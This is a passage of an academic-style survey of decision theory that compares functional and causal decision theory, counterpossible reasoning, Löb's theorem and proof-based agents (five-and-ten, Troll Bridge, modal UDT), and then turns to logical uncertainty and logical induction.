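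Suppose the list contains only *f* and *g*. The predictor modelled *d*, so if she holds the forecast fixed, *g* will seem 1,000 dollars better than *f*, and she will take both boxes. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares think she must still imagine *d* behaving in a way it actually does not.

Whether this argument succeeds depends on how the predictor came to model *d*. Suppose the predictor scanned the agent's brain last week and ran the scan on a computer. If the agent had already been computing *g* before the scan, the predictor would have modelled *g*, and this sequence of events would be possible. The difficulty for FDT′ arises only if the agent imagines swapping functions after the predictor has finished. Under MacDermott and colleagues' updateless CDT, which intervenes on a physical decision rule, the agent takes one box for much the same reason.

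A causal decision theorist will object that the agent has changed the past to fit her choice. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, uses an example of Frank Jackson's to show how natural such reasoning can be. Someone stands on top of a tall building with no safety net below. A friend tells her that if she jumped, she would die. She replies that she has no death wish, so if she jumped, there would be a net. They can both be right, because the friend holds fixed that there is no net and she holds fixed that she wants to live. The jumper's counterfactual backtracks, meaning that it supposes a different past as well as a different present. Causal decision theorists think choices should depend on counterfactuals like the friend's.

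The contingent reading of FDT thus replaces an obscure problem about impossibility with a familiar dispute about what to hold fixed, which seems to be an improvement for FDT. The agent can even avoid backtracking by supposing from the start that her function was different before the scan, though she is then evaluating a lasting trait rather than a single act.

### A twin with no shared history

The contingent reading does less well when nobody has scanned anyone. Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin on the other side of the universe, with the same payoffs as in the dilemma between exact copies. The twin's civilisation has never had contact with hers, but it arrived at the same decision function independently.

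If the agent supposes that she computes a different function, that supposition doesn't change the twin, just as with the calculators built by humans and aliens. She therefore defects, as a follower of CDT would, and so does the twin.

Yudkowsky and Soares support this result with an example. A calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the calculator in Tokyo would still be pink. Similarly, if the agent had computed a different function, her distant twin would still compute the original one. To reach mutual cooperation, she has to suppose something impossible, that the function itself returns a different output.

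She could try supposing that "the function we both compute" returns "defect", and read this phrase non-rigidly too, since there are possible worlds in which they both compute some other function. But then she is holding the match between them fixed while varying what each of them computes, as if both calculators would have been green. The match might be more than a coincidence, for example if intelligent species tend to converge on the best way of deciding. In that case she would have to suppose that a different way of deciding was best, and whether that is possible is as doubtful as whether a function's output could have been different.

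The table compares three suppositions open to an agent who knows that she computes *f*.

| What she supposes | Could it have happened? | Forecast based on an earlier scan | Choice of the distant twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her body departs from *f* at the last moment | Yes | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| She has computed another function since before the scan | Yes | Changes | Unchanged |
| *f* itself returns something else | No | Changes | Changes |

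Kocurek tests the contingent reading on Newcomb's problem, Death in Damascus and a case about smoking, and finds that it gives the answers that proponents of FDT want. None of these cases includes a twin with a separate history, so his argument removes most, but not all, of the need to suppose impossible things. The argument even covers many artificial agents that know their own code, because copies of a program usually have a common source that somebody could have written differently.

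The wider reach of the impossible supposition may not be desirable for FDT. Schwarz imagines someone deciding whether to have children, who knows that having them would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well never have existed, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So FDT recommends that he have children and be miserable. If he supposed only that he was the kind of person who stays childless, his father's choice would stay the same, and he could live happily without children.

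### Death in Damascus

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that followers of CDT cannot fairly object to impossible suppositions. Their main example comes from the story behind Ahmed's case of Death and the random coin. Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced this story into decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

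In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the world is deterministic, and Death predicts people perfectly from detailed observations of the world's past state. Death has already written down the city where he will look for the agent. She values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing costs her $1,000. She knows that if she stays, Death will be in Damascus, and that if she flees, he will be in Aleppo.

Let *q* be her credence that she will stay, which is also her credence that Death will be in Damascus. A follower of CDT holds Death's location fixed when she compares her options:

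- stay: (1 − *q*) × 1,000,000
- flee: *q* × 1,000,000 − 1,000

If she is 90% confident that she will stay, staying is worth 100,000 dollars to her and fleeing is worth 899,000. So she leans towards fleeing. But this makes her more confident that Death will be in Aleppo, and staying begins to look better. The philosopher James Joyce proposes that she keep adjusting her credences until neither option looks better than the other. If *q* is her credence that she will stay, this happens when 1 − *q* = *q* − 0.001, so *q* = 0.5005. Each option is then worth 499,500 dollars to her.

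Joyce permits her to do either at this point. Levinstein and Soares assume that she tosses a mental coin with these odds, and that Death can predict the result although she cannot. She then flees almost half the time, paying 1,000 dollars each time she does, and always dies. When a follower of FDT considers being in the other city, she supposes that Death would be there too. She values staying at nothing and fleeing at minus 1,000 dollars, so she stays.

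Staying looks like the better choice, but it does not require a counterlogical. Death observed the past, so he is like the predictor with the scan. If the agent had long been disposed to flee, Death would have seen this and written "Aleppo". As Kocurek says, she should stay on the contingent reading too.

### Does CDT suppose the impossible?

A follower of CDT who meets Death in Aleppo thinks she would have lived if she had stayed in Damascus. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she is imagining a perfect predictor making a mistake. They also repeat Yudkowsky's earlier objection about Newcomb's problem, that causal decision theorists vary the act without varying the computation behind it. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

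Schwarz replies that when causal decision theorists ask what would happen if someone took one box, they imagine that her decision function returns "one box" as well. They do not imagine that it returns "two boxes" while she, in full control of herself, takes one. He adds that Yudkowsky and Soares consider only Pearl's version of CDT, which is one of many. In his view, even Pearl's version plausibly avoids impossible suppositions, and the versions of Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms certainly do.

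The reply works if "her decision function" is non-rigid, as in Schwarz's own proposal for FDT, because the agent then imagines computing a different function, which is possible. Even if she holds *f* fixed, she can imagine her body failing to follow it, just as a broken calculator can fail to give the correct sum. The comparison rules out such a failure only because it includes the word "working".

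The word "perfect" matters in the same way in the description of Death, because a Death who merely never makes mistakes could still make one. When a predictor is fallible in the normal way, Schwarz thinks we can say in plain English that someone who finds the opaque box empty would have got nothing by taking only that box. He grants that when the predictor is very reliable, the counterfactual can also be given a backtracking reading, on which she would have got the million.

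But Yudkowsky and Soares also stipulate that the world is deterministic. The past and the laws of nature together then allow only one act. If the agent had done anything else, either a law would have failed or the past would have been different, and a follower of CDT has to say which.

### Small miracles and different pasts

David Lewis held that if an agent in a deterministic world had acted differently, the past would have been the same until shortly before her choice, when an event would have violated the actual laws of nature. Philosophers call such an event a miracle. Cian Dorr holds instead that the laws would have been intact and the past would have been slightly different all the way back to the beginning of the universe.

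The difference matters in the Death in Damascus case. With a late miracle, Death's book stays the same, and CDT is as unstable as Yudkowsky and Soares say. With a different past, Death would have observed it. If his method is reliable in every world that obeys the laws, he would have written down a different city, so a CDT agent who accepted Dorr's counterfactuals would apparently stay in Damascus too.

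Both answers lead to trouble with some bets that Gallow adapts from Arif Ahmed. In one, the agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that there are never any miracles, and she chooses between these bets:

| | No miracle | Miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet *a* | 10 dollars | 0 |
| Bet *b* | 1 dollar | 11 dollars |

She should obviously take *a*. But suppose she accepts Lewis's counterfactuals. If she is going to take *a*, she will win 10 dollars, but taking *b* would have involved a miracle and won her 11. If she is going to take *b*, she will win 1 dollar, but taking *a* would have involved a miracle and won her nothing. In both cases *b* wins her a dollar more than *a*, so according to CDT she should take *b*. A parallel bet on the initial state of the universe raises the same problem for Dorr's counterfactuals.

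Gallow accepts both that there would have been no miracle if she had chosen differently and that the initial state would have been the same if she had chosen differently. He avoids contradiction by denying that we can always combine two such statements into one. He evaluates counterfactuals with causal graphs and allows variables into the same graph only if they can take their values independently. One correct graph contains her choice and whether there is a miracle, and another contains her choice and the initial state. In each, her choice doesn't influence the other variable, so she takes bet *a*. No correct graph contains all three variables, because the initial state and the absence of miracles together determine her choice.

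The theory therefore doesn't settle whether the laws and the initial state would *both* have been the same. Gallow is unsure what an agent should do if she has to bet on the combination. He points out that she may control a combination without controlling either part. Someone who leaves a coin untossed doesn't control whether it lands heads or whether it lands tails, but she does control whether it lands on neither, since she could toss it. Schwarz, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* (2023), is unconvinced. He asks how an agent could be required to accept separate bets on the laws and the past when it is unclear whether she should accept a single bet combining them. He also wonders why two correct partial graphs should not fit into a larger one.

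Adam Elga has sharpened the problem into a proof, which Fusco (2023) discusses in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. Let *D* be a set of deterministic laws in which the agent is very confident. Let *H* say that the universe began in one of the states from which *D* leads to her raising her hand now. She faces two choices:

- She can raise her hand to bet that *D* is true, or keep it down to bet the same amount that *D* is false.
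- She receives a large prize if *H* is true, whatever she does, and a small bonus if she keeps her hand down.

It seems that she should raise her hand in the bet on the laws. In the choice about the past, which is a version of Newcomb's problem with the laws as the predictor, a follower of CDT should keep it down and take the bonus. Elga assumes that even her suppositions give no probability to impossible combinations. If she raises her hand and *D* is true, then *H* must be true. If she keeps it down and *H* is true, then *D* must be false. To favour raising her hand in the bet on the laws, she must also think *D* more probable if she raises it than its falsity is if she does not. Together these give:

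P(*H* if up) ≥ P(*D* if up) > P(not *D* if down) ≥ P(*H* if down)

She must therefore treat *H* as more probable if she raises her hand. With a large enough prize, the added probability outweighs the bonus, and she raises her hand in the choice about the past as well. No single set of credences leads CDT to the intended answer in both choices.

Fusco tries to rescue CDT by denying that the agent must evaluate both choices from the same starting credences. As in Death in Damascus, an agent who leans towards an act gains evidence about what was predicted, but here the laws play the role of the predictor. Her credences may therefore shift differently as she deliberates about each choice. Other philosophers would change CDT itself, and Gallow lists Boris Kment among them. Kment has defended a view of miracles close to Lewis's, but he allows that a law could remain a law in a world where something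 violated it.

### Laws of nature and laws of arithmetic

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that FDT agents are "no more deluded" than CDT agents, since a deterministic agent can perform only one act, just as a function can return only one output. They describe the difference between the two theories in terms of types and tokens. The word "banana", for example, contains three tokens of one type of letter, "a". A CDT agent imagines changing a token, her own act here and now, while an FDT agent imagines changing the type, and with it every token. They argue that if determinism does not stop an agent from controlling her act, the necessity of mathematics should not stop her from controlling her function's output.

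The comparison leaves out a difference in what the agent can give up. An act that the laws and the past exclude is impossible only given both of them. If she gives up either one, she has a consistent account of how she came to act differently. Lewis and Dorr disagree about which to give up, but each describes a possible world. On Kment's view the break is milder still, because the broken law remains a law. The output of *f* does not depend on anything contingent that she could give up in the same way, since given *f* and its input, the output is the same in every possible world.

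A follower of CDT supposes something equally impossible only if she holds fixed both the truth of the laws and the whole past. Elga's proof shows that this is tempting, because it would let her give both of the answers she wants. Gallow comes close to doing this, but doesn't say that the laws and the past would both have been the same. So the counter-charge succeeds against a causal decision theorist who holds both fixed, but not against CDT in general.

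Yudkowsky and Soares are still right that both theories need an account of what to hold fixed, and the bets on miracles and on the past show that causal decision theorists have not agreed on theirs. But causal decision theorists have more ways to work out their counterfactuals. A physicist can calculate what would follow from a slightly different past by putting the altered state into the equations. A program cannot work out what would follow if *f* returned "two boxes" by running *f*, because *f* will return "one box" every time as long as the hardware works.

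## Two banknotes and counterfactuals drawn from proofs

A program can also prove things about *f* without running it, which suggests a way to give FDT's suppositions a definite meaning. An agent can look for a proof that if its function returns *a*, the outcome is *u*, instead of asking what would happen if the function returned *a*. Soares and Fallenstein turned to this method after trying graphs. An agent with the complete code of its surroundings does not need to locate its copies there, because any proof about the outcome must cover every copy.

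The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs can be encoded as numbers, so PA can prove theorems about what programs return. The "if" in such a theorem is weaker than the one in everyday counterfactuals, because "if *A*, then *B*" is true whenever *A* is false, whatever *B* is. An agent with two options takes only one, so every statement of the form "if the agent takes the other option, then *B*" is true.

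### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either a 5-dollar note or a 10-dollar note, and it wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe this situation with two programs that refer to each other's code by quining. The universe program *U* returns 10 if the agent program *A* returns 10, and 5 if *A* returns 5. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of this form:

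If *A* returns 5, then *U* returns *x*, and if *A* returns 10, then *U* returns *y*.

Here *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. The agent takes the 5 if it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, and otherwise takes the 10. An agent that searches for proofs for long enough always takes the 5, even though this rule looks safe.

The explanation is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Consider the statement "if PA can prove *P*, then *P* is true". Since we trust PA, we might expect PA to prove this for every *P*. According to Löb's theorem, PA can prove it only when it can also prove *P* itself. With □*P* for "*P* is provable", the theorem is:

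If PA proves □*P* → *P*, then PA proves *P*.

So we can show that *P* is provable by showing, within PA, that *P* would be true if it were provable. This rarely helps with statements about prime numbers, because finding a proof doesn't affect the primes. But the agent acts on the proofs it finds, so a proof about the agent can make its own conclusion true.

Let *P* be the statement "if *A* returns 5, then *U* returns 5, and if *A* returns 10, then *U* returns 0". The agent goes wrong as follows:

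1. Suppose that PA proves *P*. The agent will find the proof if it searches for long enough.
2. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the 5.
3. *U* then returns 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
4. *A* does not return 10, so the second half of *P* has a false if-clause and is also true.
5. Therefore, if PA proves *P*, then *P* is true. PA can prove this, because the argument only traces what two known programs do.
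6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves *P*. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Everything the agent proves here is true. It could also prove from the code of *U* that if *A* returns 10, then *U* returns 10, which is true for the same reason. The agent's mistake is treating "if *A* returns 10, then *U* returns 0" as a reason not to take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. Thinking longer does not correct the mistake, because the proof is valid and the agent keeps the if-clause false by acting on it.

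People can have equally strange beliefs about what they won't do. Someone who is sure she will take the ten might think she would have to be blind to take the five. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this belief does her no harm, since she still sees that the five is worth less. The program loses money because its absurd belief is about the better option.

### Changing the order of the search

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they rigged the example slightly by having the agent take the 5 if it finds a suitable proof and the 10 by default. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what the two notes yield, and take the note that the proof shows to be better. Its choice then depends on which proof it finds first. If it tries short proofs before long ones, it takes the 10, because *U* is so simple that the genuine proof is very short.

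This does not work in every universe. A spurious proof relies on facts about the agent, so it hardly gets longer when the universe becomes harder to analyse. If we replace *U* with a roundabout program that provably gives the same payoffs, the shortest proof is a spurious one. The agent also needs a limit on proof length, and Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) objects that nothing in the decision problem determines this limit. Checking proofs for validity doesn't help either. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a malicious proof searcher that gives a spurious proof to an agent that acts on any valid proof it receives about the best option.

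In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) worked out when the order of the search makes an agent choose wrongly. These agents have a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any program eventually stops, and so whether any statement has a proof. For each option, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that is provable. It then takes the option with the highest recorded payoff. In the banknote example, we assume that it takes the ten if the two options tie.

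Suppose the agent tries 0 first for the ten and 5 first for the five. If PA proved that the agent does not take the ten, it would also prove every payoff for the ten. The agent would then record 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, so it would not take the ten. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent does not take the ten.

Now suppose the agent tries a payoff of 10 first for the ten. If PA proved that the agent does not take the ten, the agent would record a payoff of 10 for that note and take it, so the argument fails. Benson-Tilsen proves that trying the highest possible payoff first for every option is the only order that guarantees the best result whatever the options are worth.

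### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov had already found a more direct way to get the same effect, known as playing chicken with the universe. Before the agent compares its options, it looks for proofs that it will not take them. If it finds such a proof for some option, it immediately takes that option. As long as PA proves only truths, the agent can never find such a proof, because taking the option would make the theorem false. This rules out spurious proofs of the kind above, which depend on first proving that the agent will reject an option.

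*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* applies this rule to Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. The universe program runs *A* once to decide whether to fill the opaque box, and again to see what the agent takes. From this code, PA proves that the payoff is 1,000,000 if *A* returns "one box" and 1,000 if *A* returns "two boxes". Suppose PA also proved that one-boxing pays 42. Since the payoff cannot be both, PA could then prove that *A* does not return "one box". The chicken rule would make the agent return "one box", and PA would have proved a falsehood. So PA proves no other payoff for either action, and the agent takes one box.

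The agent can work out from the code how its function is connected to the forecast, so nobody has to draw an arrow from one to the other. It would succeed even if someone had scrambled the code, provided that PA could prove the scrambled and original programs equivalent.

The rule requires an oracle that nobody can build. It also makes the agent give up if no payoff is provable for some option, which Slepnev expected to happen often in games where the players differ. Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent sabotages its own self-knowledge, and doubts that it would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code.

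### The modal version

A later version of updateless decision theory, modal UDT, gets the benefit of the chicken rule from its search order alone. The agent starts with the best possible outcome and checks whether any option provably leads to it. If none does, it moves to the next best outcome. It takes the first option for which it finds such a proof, or a default option if it finds none.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent might first search for a proof that taking the 5 yields 10 dollars. If there were one, the agent would take the 5 and get only 5 dollars, so PA would have proved something false. The agent therefore finds no such proof and searches for a proof that taking the 10 yields 10 dollars. It finds an easy one from *U*'s code and takes the 10. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, apply the same search to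 a Prisoner's Dilemma between exact copies. Neither option provably yields the best payoff, which goes to a player who defects against a cooperator. Cooperation provably yields the next best, so the agent cooperates.

Modal UDT takes its name from modal logic, where the sign □ often means "necessarily". In provability logic, the branch described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, it means "provably". Provability logic can express much less than PA, but an ordinary computer can work out what modal UDT does in any problem written in this logic, even though the agent itself needs an oracle.

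For any problem in which the outcome provably depends only on what the agent does, and not on how it reasons, modal UDT gets the best available result if we add suitable true axioms to PA. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* strengthens this by showing that modal UDT does at least as well as any rival theory expressible in the logic, provided modal UDT's axioms can prove what the rival would choose and what it would get. But no single set of axioms works for every problem, because for any version of modal UDT, someone can write a problem that computes which option that version takes and gives a worse result for that option than for another.

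Other problems arise when the predictor also relies on proofs, as Soares and Fallenstein anticipated. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box only if PA proves that the agent will take one box. To show that taking both boxes pays 1,000 dollars, the agent would have to prove that no such proof exists. But if PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so a proof that some statement is unprovable would be a proof that PA is consistent. Gödel showed that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which also follows from Löb's theorem. The agent therefore takes its default option. Even if the default is to take one box, PA cannot prove that the agent will fall back on it, so the box is empty.

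Being good at prediction can also be a disadvantage. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which a human and an agent who can simulate her each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player wins their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, so she confidently writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

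Modal UDT's most telling failure as a theory of counterfactuals comes when it analyses another program. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "Low", in an environment where the payoff is 3 for "High", 2 for "Med" and 1 for "Low". If modal UDT considers "Med" before "High", it identifies "Med" as the program's best option, because PA proves that the program does not return "Med" and therefore also proves that if it does, the payoff is 3. If modal UDT relied on such a proof about its own options, it would take the action and contradict the proof, but its conclusion here does not affect what the other program does. Modal UDT can therefore choose the right action for itself without correctly determining what would have happened if it had acted differently.

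### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem that defeats these repairs, and Abram Demski presented it as a story about a troll. A traveller can cross a bridge or wade through a stream. The troll will blow up the bridge if the traveller crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, it does so exactly when she crosses and PA is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, wading 0 and being blown up −10. The traveller is a program that crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10.

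*A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* contains an earlier form of the problem, with different payoffs and no troll. Its argument goes through in PA:

1. Suppose that the agent crosses and that PA is consistent.
2. The agent crosses only if it finds a proof, so PA proves that crossing yields 10.
3. PA can verify that this proof exists, so it also proves that the agent crosses.
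4. PA therefore proves that the payoff is 10. Given the troll's rule, PA has proved its own consistency.
5. Only an inconsistent PA could do this, which contradicts the supposition.

So PA proves that if the agent crosses, PA is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. The agent wades through the stream.

Wading is reasonable for an agent that insists on proof, since it cannot prove that the bridge is safe. But this agent is certain that crossing would be a disaster, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. The chicken rule does not help, because PA cannot prove that the agent stays off the bridge. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that crossing yields 10, and the agent would cross. Scott Garrabrant had conjectured, roughly, that an implication is a genuine counterfactual if PA can prove it but cannot refute its if-clause. The implication from crossing to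 disaster passes this test but still seems wrong.

*A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* faults the inference from the agent's crossing to the success of its proof search, which it calls "causally backwards" because the search causes the crossing. An onlooker who knew the code and saw the agent cross could correctly infer that the search had succeeded. But an agent deciding whether to cross should not treat its own choice as evidence about arithmetic. Drescher's agent made the same mistake when it inferred that if it chose its sixth option, that option must be worth at least 7.

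### Probabilities and random exploration

No real machine can be certain how it will behave, if only because its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this uncertainty doesn't remove these problems, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the usual mistake within that 95%. Expecting hardware failures can also distort the agent's view of the alternatives. In their example, an agent almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It keeps going left only because it thinks that going right would be terrible, since it would then be insane.

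Troll Bridge has a version for agents that use probabilities. The agent assigns probability 1 to whatever PA proves and takes the option with the higher expected utility. The agent also has a probabilistic chicken rule, which makes it cross if it assigns crossing a probability of zero. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule.

If the agent thought that crossing carried a 1% risk of an explosion, it would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8 and cross. But suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10. The agent is then certain of this and prefers the stream, so it would cross only because of the chicken rule, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent stays off the bridge. It would stay off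 even if the explosion were worth only −0.000001, because it is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, and so sees no chance of gaining 10.

This argument is less secure for agents with limited reasoning. If "provable" means provable in PA, such an agent might not have found the proof yet and might still cross. If it means provable by the agent's own limited search, the ordinary form of Löb's theorem does not apply. There are versions of the theorem for proofs of bounded length, but someone would have to check that they fit the agent.

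The agent can also learn what its options lead to by trying them. In epsilon-exploration, the agent takes a random option on a small fraction of occasions. If it faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly, it will sometimes take the ten and see that it gets 10 dollars. The agent must not be able to foresee when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about the others. One way to ensure this is to make it choose differently whenever it is too sure what it will do, much as the chicken rule does.

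Exploration shows an agent what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action regularly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read her source code. A random theft might go well for her, since the interviewer could not have predicted it or might excuse it as a one-off. If she were disposed to steal, the interviewer would see this and not hire her. The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. An agent that normally takes one box, but takes both on rare occasions that the predictor cannot foresee, will still find the million there. It will learn that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, which is the causal theorist's counterfactual rather than FDT's.

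In Troll Bridge, the troll can count random exploration as a bad reason to cross. Every exploratory crossing then ends in an explosion, and the agent again concludes from Löb's theorem that deliberate crossings would too. Demski argues that even an agent that uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, could cross safely many times, then discover the proof and never cross again. A simple learner that doesn't reason about its own code can avoid this if it starts out optimistic enough to cross deliberately.

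Probabilities do help with another problem that Löb's theorem creates. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents keep their properties over time. Earlier work required agents to prove that their actions would meet certain criteria, which Löb's theorem made very difficult. Demski and colleagues sketch positive results for agents that maximise expected utility, including some that follow versions of updateless decision theory. But an agent can be stable in this sense and still have the wrong counterfactuals, like the agent that takes the 5.

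### Proofs and surgery on a graph

Intervening on a graph avoids both the five-and-ten mistake and the Troll Bridge mistake. In the graph for the two banknotes, *F* is the output of the agent's function, and *U* := *F*. When the agent sets *F* to 10, *U* becomes 10, even if she has already proved that *F* is 5.

A graph for Troll Bridge would have one path from the consistency of PA through the proof search to *F*, and an arrow from the consistency of PA to what happens on the bridge. Setting *F* to "cross" cuts the path into *F*, so the agent keeps her credence that PA is consistent. If that credence is 99%, she values crossing at 9.8.

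The graph gives this answer only because whoever drew it had decided that the consistency of PA affects the agent's choice and not the reverse. PA cannot determine that direction, just as logic could not determine the direction of the arrow between 123 × 456 and its double. In Newcomb's problem, the proof-searching agent discovers from the code that the forecast depends on its output, whereas a follower of FDT has to be given the arrow. An agent that combined the two methods would still need to tell which of the implications it can prove describe effects of its choice.

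This is easy for an outside observer. Demski and Garrabrant point out that when we ask how different agents would do in the same problem, we have already divided the universe into an agent and a surrounding world with a gap where the agent goes, "which is most of the work". An agent inside the universe has to find that division itself.

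## A distant digit of pi and probabilities for settled facts

An agent inside the universe has to choose before it has proved everything that bears on its choice, so it needs credences about mathematical facts it has not worked out. In the usual test case, someone offers a bettor a ticket that pays 100 dollars if a certain distant digit of pi is 7. She can't compute the digit in time and has no other information about it. Since 7 seems to appear in pi about as often as each of the other nine digits, she gives it credence 0.1 and will pay up to 10 dollars for the ticket.

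This looks sensible, and Yudkowsky's forced choice between two gambles suggested that people have usable credences of this kind. A follower of FDT could have them about the output of her own function. She might then hope to use them to work out what would follow if the function returned "two boxes". This works only if the credences are rational and also support counterfactuals, which is harder to show.

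### Why the axioms leave no room for doubt

According to the standard axioms of probability, no statement has a probability below 0, every logical truth has probability 1, and the probability that one of two incompatible statements is true is the sum of their probabilities. Therefore, if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the basic facts of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Anyone who obeys the axioms must then be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and the claim must get probability 0. Either way, a credence of 0.1 violates the axioms. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950.

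The axioms have no such difficulty with ordinary ignorance. Suppose an observer knows which program a computer is running but not what it will print. A coin toss she didn't see may have determined the input, or the program may work out whether a distant digit of pi is even, a calculation she hasn't done. The axioms allow her to be unsure about the coin but not about the digit, although the digit is the one she could work out just by thinking.

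One of the main arguments for the axioms relies on Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each look fair by someone's own credences but together lose her money in every possible world. Suppose the bettor pays 10 dollars for her ticket and the digit is in fact 3. The digit is 3 in every possible world, so she loses money in all of them. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out that, by this standard, a bookie can exploit anyone who lacks even one logical fact that he knows. Some philosophers accept this result and say that an ideally rational person would know every digit. They may be right, but that doesn't help someone who has to decide what to pay for the ticket.

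### Savage's problem and some repairs

The statistician Leonard Savage, who had done much to develop the theory of subjective probability, wrote in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967) that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of pi would need to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox.

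Suppose the ticket costs 5 dollars. Buying it without computing the digit is worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5 dollars to the bettor. If she could compute the digit first, she would buy the ticket only if the digit was 7, which is worth 0.1 × 95 = 9.50 dollars. She should therefore pay up to 4.50 dollars for the computation. If it costs more, she should bet without it. The theory can't account for this, because someone who obeyed its axioms would already be certain of the digit and would pay nothing to compute it.

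The philosopher Ian Hacking responded the same year in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He proposed replacing logical possibility with possibility for a particular person, which includes whatever she does not know to be false. She can know some facts without knowing everything that follows from them. She has to give a logical truth probability 1 only if she knows that it is one, and a Dutch book counts against her only if she could tell from what she knows that she was bound to lose. Later philosophers made the same change to another argument for the axioms, the argument that anyone who violates them could have had credences closer to the truth in every possible world. If "possible" means possible for all she knows, that argument doesn't require her to know distant digits either.

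Hacking's proposal permits, but doesn't recommend, a credence of 0.1 in the digit being 7. The bettor knows that the digit takes exactly one of ten values, so her ten credences must add up to 1. She could meet this condition with 0.91 for 7 and 0.01 for each of the others.

Daniel Garber came to the problem from the philosophy of science. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. When Einstein showed that general relativity implies the drift, they took this as strong evidence for relativity. But if they were already certain of the drift, conditioning on it could not change any of their credences. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber proposed that they had instead learned that the theory implies the drift. He treats this implication as a separate sentence that a scientist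 can be unsure about. Suppose, for illustration, that an astronomer gives relativity credence 0.3 and thinks it four times as likely to imply the drift if it is true as if it is false. Discovering the implication should raise her credence in relativity to 0.3 × 4 / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7), or about 0.63. Garber still requires her to recognise every truth of elementary logic, such as "A or not A".

In 2004, the logician Haim Gaifman suggested that people's probabilities need to be coherent only over a limited set of sentences, and only with respect to implications they can establish with limited effort. On this view, the bettor can consider just the ten sentences about her digit and give each a probability of 0.1.

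These proposals all allow for doubt about mathematics by relaxing the axioms. But a bettor also needs to know which credences to start with and how to revise them as she keeps thinking.

### A market in mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's credences as prices in an imaginary stock market. Each sentence of mathematics has a share that pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 10 cents corresponds to a credence of 0.1. The reasoner posts new prices every day and must buy and sell at them. Proofs arrive slowly. In the standard example, the reasoner receives on day *n* every theorem that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most *n* characters.

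The reasoner's opponents are traders, which are programs that take the day's number and the history of prices and place orders. A trader's running time on day *n* is bounded by a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, so traders can compute for longer each successive day but can't run searches that take exponential time. A trader needs no built-in mathematical knowledge. One might compare each sentence with its double negation, buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other.

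Suppose the reasoner keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. The trader risks a limited sum before the proof arrives, then makes 50 cents a day without risk. Garrabrant and colleagues call this exploitation.

To define it precisely, they need a way to value shares in sentences that nobody has settled. They consider every assignment *W* of "true" and "false" to sentences that respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and fits the theorems proved so far. Let *D*ₙ be the set of theorems proved by day *n*, and *T*ᵢ the trades on day *i*, including the money spent or received. A trader exploits the market if the values

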